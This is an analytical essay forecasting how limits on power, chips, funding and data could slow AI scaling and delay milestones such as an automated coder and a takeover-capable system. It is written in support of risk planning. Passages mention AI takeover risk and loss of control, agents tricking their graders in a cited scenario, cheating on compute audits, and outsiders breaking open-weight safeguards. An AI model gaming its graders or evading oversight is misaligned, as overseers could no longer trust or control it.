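AI companies could also run out of text to train on. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and in 2024 Epoch AI expected it to grow by only half by 2030. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of scaling, projects that human-written text will run out around the end of the decade. Forecasters worry about this less than they once did, because companies can train on AI-generated material, and reinforcement learning depends more on tasks with checkable answers than on text.

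Funding could shrink more suddenly than any other input. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach an annual rate of $1 trillion around the end of 2028. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites industry estimates that all AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, or about $1 trillion a year on average. One company can't spend as much as the whole industry, so either those estimates are far too low or Anthropic's growth has to slow within about two years.

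The Bank of England expected about half of that sum to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, noted in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) that large American technology firms were borrowing for a rising share of their AI spending. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the scale and breadth of this financing were making the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's estimate that the big cloud companies' AI-related bond sales would more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with sound credit ratings. If AI revenue fell short of lenders' expectations, they could stop lending within weeks, even if power and chips were still available.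 The existing chips would keep running, so computing power would level off rather than fall.

Published views on when scaling will slow differ by a few years. *Slowdown After 2028* expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so matching the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in computing power, investment, data and energy can all continue until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown. Epoch AI expects power to be the first limit on a single giant training run, around 2030, while the arithmetic above suggests that chips and money will limit the leading companies' total computing power a year or two earlier.

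### What ten times the computing power buys

Even with unlimited inputs, each improvement in a model's predictions takes more resources than the last. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers score these predictions by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is called the loss. A model that gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a 25% chance gives a loss of 1.39.

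A scaling law relates the loss *L* to the computing power *C* spent on training:

*L* = *L*₀ + *k* × *C*^(−*a*)

*L*₀ is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent *a* determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as computing power grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 from experiments with small models. At that exponent, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible loss by 19%, since 10^(−0.093) ≈ 0.81.

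Suppose the reducible loss starts at 1. It falls to 0.81 after one tenfold increase in computing power, 0.65 after two, 0.53 after three and 0.42 after four. The fourth increase removes only about half as much loss as the first and takes a thousand times as much additional computing power. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the computing power. That would take a little over five years at fourfold growth a year, and eight years at the 2.5-fold growth of chip sales.

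A scaling law predicts loss, however, and loss is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although they were nearly three years apart. AI made some of its fastest progress between those two models, but someone tracking only this loss would have concluded that it had stalled.

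The recent fall in loss is just as hard to interpret. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration range from fourfold to tenfold, and that other measures of capability have not sped up to match. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. OpenAI has also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the score.

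Most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from two other uses of computing power, reinforcement learning and reasoning. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so each answer takes more computing power.

Anthropic's figures show how much such methods can raise ability without improving loss. Kaplan (2026) published them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to OpenAI. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The comparison is loose because the test conditions varied. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar effect across the industry, with the best score on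 its index rising 90% faster from April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

These methods have their own costs. A company pays for a larger training run once, but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, which adds to the shortage of capacity for running AI. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a day-long task may take hours of computing and yield only one piece of information, whether it succeeded, while pretraining gets a little information from every token. But METR's November time horizons show no sign yet that the boost from reinforcement learning is fading.

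### An ability that scaling might not supply

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in which 76% of researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. If they are right, plentiful power, chips and money would probably not be enough to reach AGI.

The best argument for their view is that language models don't learn on the job as people do. A new accountant makes mistakes in the first month, remembers the corrections, and after a year knows the clients, the software and whom to ask. A language model can keep notes and reread them, but its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release. More training makes the model better at starting a job, but doesn't give it the experience a person gains by doing that job. AGI as the LEAP panel defines it has to beat strong professionals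 in every non-physical occupation, and much of what they know isn't written down. METR's time horizons would hardly reveal this weakness, because METR compares AI with people who are also new to the task.

Models also need far more examples than people do. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while large language models train on trillions. This hardly matters in fields like programming, where a computer can set and grade thousands of practice tasks, but it matters a lot in work like managing a merger or a long lawsuit, where one result takes years to arrive and depends on many things besides the decisions made.

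But an AI doesn't have to learn the way a person does. A company could retrain a model every few weeks on the records of thousands of copies at work, so that each copy learned from the experience of all of them. If learning on the job does require a new method, researchers may find one, perhaps with the help of AI, and AGI would be delayed by the time that took.

Scores on one relevant test have risen very quickly since the survey. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the rules as it plays. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup. This is strong evidence that AI can learn new rules from limited experience, but weaker evidence that it can learn on the job, because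 the test does not require a model to retain anything for months.

The score also doesn't show whether scaling was enough, since new methods may have produced much of the gain. It is similarly unclear whether the survey's phrase "current approaches" includes newer methods such as reasoning models, which were only a few months old in March 2025. A researcher who took the phrase to mean pretraining could turn out to be right even if AGI arrives soon.

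*Slowdown After 2028* raises a related doubt, that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has from pretraining. The gains would then run out once training had brought out all of those abilities, and further progress would again depend on the slow returns of the scaling law. AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026, which makes this less plausible because no training text contained the answers. However, pretraining could still have supplied all the necessary techniques, so that the models only had to combine them.

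### How much progress comes from computing power

A shortage of chips would matter less if most progress came from better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports, citing a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, that many took far less.

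That is less than five times the compute used to train GPT-4. If the largest training runs had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, they would now exceed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over 30 times as much as these Claude models used. Other companies may have used far more compute, but Anthropic reached the frontier without it.

Performing 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would cost about $140 million, assuming the chips rent for $2 an hour each and run at 40% of their peak speed. Anthropic spends nearly 70 times that on computing and infrastructure in a quarter, so most of its computing power presumably goes to customers and experiments. A chip shortage would affect its models mainly by limiting those uses.

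An outside estimate is consistent with Kaplan's statement. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. But such a split understates the role of computing power, because algorithms also depend on it in at least two ways.

Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under this formula, quadrupling research compute with no extra labour makes progress 1.9 times as fast. He argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic from 80% to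 less than half.

Many algorithms also help only in large training runs. Earlier research had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Even after including published estimates for the components they couldn't test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

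Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer. The older design it replaced needed 7.9 times as much computing power to match a small transformer at an easy target, and 29 times as much at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to a 352-fold advantage at the scale of 2023. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on computing power could substantially slow algorithmic progress too. Researchers limited to small runs might miss a valuable algorithm because its advantage at that scale would be too small to stand out.

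The study extrapolates a long way, since its largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and all other advances since 2023. But the problem it identifies affects other estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, and its main method assumes that an improvement is worth the same at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which better algorithms add nothing until a company has enough training compute to use them. In that case, automating AI research would produce many excellent algorithms that companies couldn't benefit from until they had more chips.

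Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks it is weak. How much it matters depends on how people measure progress. If they compare today's algorithms with those of 2012 at today's scale, they credit the algorithms with gains that also required a decade of growth in computing power. He guesses that AI companies compare their algorithms every few months, and computing power grows much less in that time.

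He illustrates the difference with a hypothetical technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the advantage grows steadily between those points, and training compute grows fourfold a year, the advantage would increase by only about 5% in four months. A company that measured its progress over those four months would therefore only slightly overstate the contribution of algorithms.

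The Claude figures support Davidson more than Gundlach and colleagues, because they show large recent gains in models of moderate size. But they don't show that Anthropic could have found those gains without its growing supply of research compute. If computing power stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow, but there is little reason to expect it to stop.

### Slower progress to 2030

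Governments have begun to plan for a slowdown in AI as well as for rapid progress. In February 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios to 2030 for how AI innovation might advance or slow down.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes two futures in which progress slows. In both, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030, so neither includes AGI. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI widely, job losses stay within certain sectors and roles, and security measures contain most harms. In "Open Frontier", AI spreads much further, partly through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Job losses are considerable, and many harms are hard to contain with security measures.

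The office gives no probabilities, and it deliberately leaves out any UK government response so that officials can test policies against each scenario. It expects capabilities to keep improving even in a significant slowdown, because companies would find new ways to build existing AI into products. It also warns that AI could do serious harm without dramatic gains in capability, such as through cyberattacks, human dependence on AI and systems operating outside human control. Slower progress at the frontier could make some of these harms harder to contain, because makers of open-weight models would have time to catch up, and no company can monitor or switch off a model that other people run on their own computers.

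## How a slowdown in scaling moves the dates

A slowdown in scaling would generally delay distant milestones more than near ones. A milestone forecast for next year might still arrive on time, while one forecast for 2035 could slip by a decade. The length of the delay also depends on when the slowdown starts and how severe it is.

### A model in which progress follows computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much slower growth in computing power would delay METR's time horizons. Their model has two equations:

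*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*dA/dt* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *Y* is the time horizon at 50% success, *C* is the computing power used for training, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *E* is the computing power used for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, *A* × *C*. The second equation is the one behind most takeoff estimates with research labour left out, so only experiments improve the algorithms.

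Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. If experiments grow steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value, because algorithms that improve too fast push it down and algorithms that improve too slowly let it rise. It is constant only when

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens for each 1% of extra effective compute. If a company always splits its research computing power between training and experiments in the same proportions, *C* and *E* both grow as fast as the total, and

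growth rate of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025, which under this equation means that γ stayed the same. It could change as models improve, but if it doesn't, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a λ/β of about 0.95 from earlier research. With those values, ten times the research compute makes the time horizon 7.7 times as long. Larger training runs contribute a factor of 2.8, and better algorithms from more experiments contribute a factor of 2.7. If the second equation also includes human researchers, and their number keeps growing, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

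The estimate of γ comes from two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms but differ in training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. If γ is constant, the results should lie on parallel straight lines on a logarithmic plot. The 30 data points came close, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because the models differed in how efficiently they used their training compute. Correcting for that raised the explained variation to 95%.

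This is modest evidence, because it covers only two families and because Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They don't consider it decisive. A version in which γ gradually falls fits the data a little better, at 97%.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing up to 2030, which imply that its computing power will roughly follow the old trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. AI would then complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, AI would complete them seven years late. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has further to go when the slowdown starts. If γ also falls, the delays grow further, and AI would complete week-long tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

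### How well the model has held up

Whitfill and colleagues leave out research labour, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Their result still holds if AI researchers replace human ones, so that research labour grows with computing power and better algorithms, as long as this feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Algorithms then improve faster than before, but still in proportion to the growth of computing power, so halving that growth still halves progress in the long run. If the feedback can sustain itself, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips, and the model no longer applies.

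The other main assumption in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, steady growth, has already failed. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, within the period that the model treats as steady. The latest doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues at METR is 3.6 months instead of seven. In the model, that would require the growth rate of research compute to almost double. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on computing has grown only three- to fourfold a year, and cheaper chips do not make up the difference.

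One likely cause of the extra speed is that companies have shifted training compute to reinforcement learning. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, so from here it can grow only as fast as total training compute. That supports the prediction in *METR Time Horizons* that the boost will fade. Another likely cause is AI's help with research. METR considers this the main cause at Anthropic, but Tadepalli's emphasis on research compute fits the model better.

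The model therefore failed to predict the acceleration, but it could still be roughly right about a slowdown. Reinforcement learning and AI systems that do research both depend on computing power, so slower growth in its supply would hold both back.

The value of γ is uncertain too. Whitfill and colleagues use it to calculate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The sixfold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* falls well within that range, as would almost any other published figure. Part of the past growth also took place in the easy range that Fithian identified, so it may make computing power look more productive than it will be at longer horizons. The true delays would then be longer.

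### A rule for moving a date

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for other milestones. Suppose that progress continues at its old speed until year *s* and then falls to a fraction *k* of that speed. A milestone due in year *T* still needs *T* − *s* years of progress at the old speed, and each of those years now takes 1/*k* years:

new date = *s* + (*T* − *s*) / *k*

If the pace of progress halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 moves to 2030, and one due in 2032 moves to 2036. The gap between them doubles from three years to six. A milestone due in 2027 doesn't move. If progress nearly stops in 2028, everything due after that is delayed until researchers find a new method, and the rule cannot predict when that will happen.

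If progress follows computing power, *k* is the logarithm of the new yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of the old one. If computing power grows 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, *k* is about one half. 80,000 Hours describes a more severe case in which, from 2029, the makers of chip-making equipment can support only 20% more chip production each year. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year, and *k* would be about 0.37. 80,000 Hours itself estimates that two years of progress would then take three to five years, or five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically. Those ranges correspond to *k* values from about 0.7 down to 0.3.

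A *k* of one quarter from 2028 gives delays similar to those that Whitfill and colleagues found. A milestone due in spring 2029 would slip by four years, and one due in spring 2030 by seven. Because AI has advanced since they wrote, the next table applies the same slowdown to METR's latest figures. It shows when AI would complete tasks of one working month (167 hours). The projection starts in November 2026 from a horizon of 27 hours at 50% reliability or roughly seven hours at 80%.

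| Doubling time before 2028 | Reliability | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 50% | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 80% | April 2028 | January 2029 |
| 7 months | 50% | June 2028 | September 2029 |
| 7 months | 80% | July 2029 | Spring 2034 |

At the recent pace of progress, the seven-year delay at 80% reliability shrinks to nine months, because most of the progress happens before the slowdown starts. The pace of progress over the next year therefore matters as much as the severity of a later slowdown.

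### The worked example at half speed

Forecast A in the worked example gave a 53% chance that a takeover-capable system would exist by January 2035. Now suppose that progress runs at half speed from January 2028, both before and after the Automated Coder (AC). The seven years from then to January 2035 bring only three and a half years of normal progress, so the chance by January 2035 is what it would otherwise have been by mid-2031:

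25% × 62% + 50% × 30% = 30.5%

The chance of an AC is 62% by mid-2030, which allows for the one-year lag, and 30% by mid-2028, which allows for the three-year lag. The ten-year lag still adds nothing.

| Chance of a takeover-capable system | No slowdown | Half speed from 2028 | Quarter speed from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | January 2029 | January 2030 | January 2032 |
| 10% | January 2030 | January 2032 | January 2036 |
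| 25% | January 2031 | January 2034 | January 2040 |
| 50% | January 2034 | January 2040 | January 2052 |

If scaling proceeds at half speed, the median date moves back six years, but the 10% date moves back only two. People preparing for an early loss of control would gain much less time than the change in the median suggests.

Most of the fall from 53% to about 30% comes from the longer lags. If the slowdown delayed the AC but left the lags unchanged, the chance by January 2035 would be 46%. An AI that can automate research might keep improving quickly without many new chips, so the slowdown might stretch the lags less than the time before the AC. The chance would then be between about 30% and 46%.

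When it is uncertain whether the slowdown will happen, the correct method is to average the probabilities with and without it, not the dates. With a 50% chance of the half-speed slowdown, the chance of a takeover-capable system by January 2035 is about 42%. The date by which that chance reaches 10% moves only from January to April 2030, because most of the early risk comes from the cases without a slowdown.

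### Forecasts that already include a slowdown

The rule works for forecasts that only extend a past trend. Many published dates already allow for slower scaling, so applying the rule to them counts the slowdown twice.

Forecast A is partly affected. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training compute and the human research workforce to grow more slowly, and the AI Futures Model behind the forecast has compute growth slowing gradually. The 30% figure therefore describes a slowdown to half the speed already assumed in the model, which is more severe than a halving of today's speed. For an ordinary chip shortage of the kind the model includes, 53% may need little or no correction.

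Expert surveys are harder to correct, because nobody knows what each respondent assumed. The LEAP panel's question did not tell experts to assume continued scaling, so an expert who expected chips to run short in 2029 would presumably have given a later date for AGI. Applying the half-speed rule to forecast B would move its 10% date from spring 2037 to mid-2046, but the experts' answers might already include much of that nine-year delay.

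### Does the yearly chance fall after 2030?

80,000 Hours argues that AGI is most likely to arrive while computing power and research staff are growing fastest. Nobody knows how much of either AGI requires, but the faster they grow, the more likely they are to reach the required amount in any given year. It therefore expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall substantially as growth slows, if AI capable of contributing to AI research hasn't arrived by some point between 2028 and 2032.

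Assuming no major pause, it gives very rough probabilities of 40% that transformative AI arrives within the next few years, 30% that it arrives more slowly but before 2036, and 30% for later dates and other outcomes. It says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

If the first scenario runs to the end of 2029, its probability averages about 13 percentage points a year. The second scenario covers the six years from 2030 to 2035 and averages 5 points a year, which is less than half as much. Part of this drop occurs because 40% of the probability has already gone to earlier years. If transformative AI has not arrived by the start of 2030, the second scenario has a 50% chance (30 ÷ 60), or about 11% a year. The equivalent figure for the first period is about 16% a year, so the yearly chance, given that transformative AI has not yet arrived, falls by about a third.

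The strongest reason to doubt even that fall is that effort would remain high after its growth slowed. In 2032, AI companies would still have far more chips than they have today, even if they were adding them slowly. If new methods come in proportion to total effort, researchers would find them at least as often as now. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, as they do in the research equation, constant effort would produce fewer and fewer of them. 80,000 Hours notes that new sources of progress have appeared every one or two years, and more fundamental advances, such as the transformer, about once a decade. All of them, however, appeared while effort was growing rapidly.

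AI companies might also overcome these limits. If AI earned trillions of dollars a year, they could pay two or three times as much for electricity and finance many more chip factories. TSMC, which makes all the leading AI chips, has spent only $150 billion on factories and equipment in the past five years. New factories still take years to build, so higher revenue would more easily shorten a slowdown than prevent one.

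Another objection is that AI might need years of data from offices, laboratories and robots before it could do most jobs. Such data would accumulate as companies adopted AI, even if training runs stopped growing, so the yearly chance of AGI could be higher in the 2030s than now. AGI in the LEAP panel's sense would then arrive late, but an AC, which needs mostly programming skill, could still arrive before the limits on scaling take effect.

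### Where a plateau falls

A plateau, in which progress almost stops, could come before AC, between AC and a takeover-capable system, or after a takeover-capable system exists. Chip supplies and investors' confidence have no connection with the level at which AI becomes dangerous, so nothing ensures that a plateau would come at a safe point. With forecast A and the lags from the worked example, the chances are:

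| Plateau begins | Before AC | After AC but before takeover capability | After takeover capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| January 2030 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| January 2032 | 32% | 32% | 36% |

The zero follows from the example's assumptions that no AC arrives before 2027 and every lag lasts at least a year. In their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone beyond AC, in 2027. Using those forecasts would move much of the probability to the right.

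A plateau before AC would make a severe active loss of control unlikely while it lasted. Passive loss could continue, because institutions could keep handing decisions to the AI they already had. In one of the five scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI*, good training data runs out, agents learn to trick the software that grades them, funding dries up, and progress has levelled off by late 2026. Real progress did not level off by then, but the same causes could still produce a later plateau.

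A plateau between AC and takeover capability would be less stable. Companies would have an enormous automated workforce to search for new methods, and they could put any new method into use almost immediately. But if a chip shortage caused the plateau, that workforce would still have to wait for experiments to run, and the plateau could last for years.

If progress stopped only after a takeover-capable system existed, the world would already be in what Stix and colleagues call a state of vulnerability. The plateau would prevent stronger systems and give defenders time to study the existing ones. But whether people lost control would depend on the systems' propensities, the access people gave them and the safeguards, none of which slower scaling improves by itself.

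### Whether delay makes AI safer

If a takeover-capable system arrives despite a delay, the delay reduces the eventual risk only if it lowers *p*, the chance in the worked example that people then lose control. A delay that leaves *p* unchanged still has value, because people have more time before they face the danger.

There are good reasons to think *p* would fall. Researchers could develop better ways to inspect and control AI, governments could pass and enforce laws, and companies could secure their systems. In one ending of CFG's plateau scenario, AI stocks fall in 2027 after an off-hand remark about a new "AI winter", but the technology remains useful. Doctors learn to check its recommendations, large organisations adopt better cyber defences, and most people have time to adapt. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk suggest the benefit could be large if people use the time for safety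 work, but a plateau might make that work seem less urgent.

Delay could also raise *p*. While capability stood still, companies would probably connect AI agents to more banks, power grids and government offices. A later improvement could then make those agents dangerous when they already had broad access. Rivals would also have time to catch up, which could eliminate the kind of lead that makes the switch to a safer design possible in *AI 2027*.

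A plateau could end abruptly if computing power kept growing during it. Suppose current methods stop producing gains and progress stalls for five years, while computing power grows by 50% a year. By the end, computing power would be 7.6 times what it was at the start, and the first company to find a better method could use that capacity at once. The lag between AC and a takeover-capable system might then be much shorter than it would be today.

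CFG's other ending describes such a breakthrough. A company's last large training run, which uses a new method, unexpectedly produces a reliable agent. Four months later, a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability, with safeguards against malicious retraining. Outsiders break the safeguards by December 2027, and automated attacks overwhelm small firms and local governments. The story is invented and ends in widespread cybercrime, not a takeover. But its policymakers treat the first breakthrough as an isolated success, which shows why a quiet period might leave governments unprepared.

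The effect of a slowdown therefore depends largely on its cause. A chip shortage leaves little hardware idle, and outsiders can watch it ease as factories open, so it would probably give the most useful warning. If AI is missing an essential ability, hardware and access could both build up until somebody finds the solution. A collapse in funding would leave existing chips running but might cut safety teams too. I expect a chip shortage to lower *p* and a missing ability to have a less certain effect, although nobody has measured either.

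### Pacing is different from a plateau

Companies or governments could also deliberately slow AI development, which people in the field call pacing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies move computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. In their example, the share of computing power used for this research falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

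Each company would log all its computing work, sort it into capabilities research and other uses, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of the projects it had classed as other uses, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version could not withstand determined cheating, such as renting chips outside the audit or labeling capabilities research as something else. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat.

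The model of Whitfill and colleagues suggests that a single reallocation would have a limited effect. Reducing research's share of compute from 66% to 20% cuts research compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute keeps growing threefold a year, its research compute returns to the old level after about 13 months. Progress would then approach its old speed, about 13 months behind schedule. For a lasting slowdown, the company would have to keep reducing the share or accept a fixed cap on research compute.

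Unlike a plateau, pacing lets people choose when to slow down and what must happen before they speed up again. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki in which companies would not cross agreed limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone, so the length of the delay would depend on progress on safety. But a company can also abandon pacing overnight and return its chips to research, which it could not do if the slowdown came from a chip shortage.

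Pacing also restrains only those who take part. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that this problem is made worse by Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some proposed agreements rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and if modest clusters are enough, far more of them need monitoring. A reply noted that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

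The two kinds of slowdown also require different corrections to a forecast. The AI Futures Project's dates already include some slowing of compute growth but no deliberate slowdown of AI. A reader who expects a deliberate slowdown to work should therefore add the full delay to those dates, while one who expects a chip shortage should add only the delay that the model doesn't already include.
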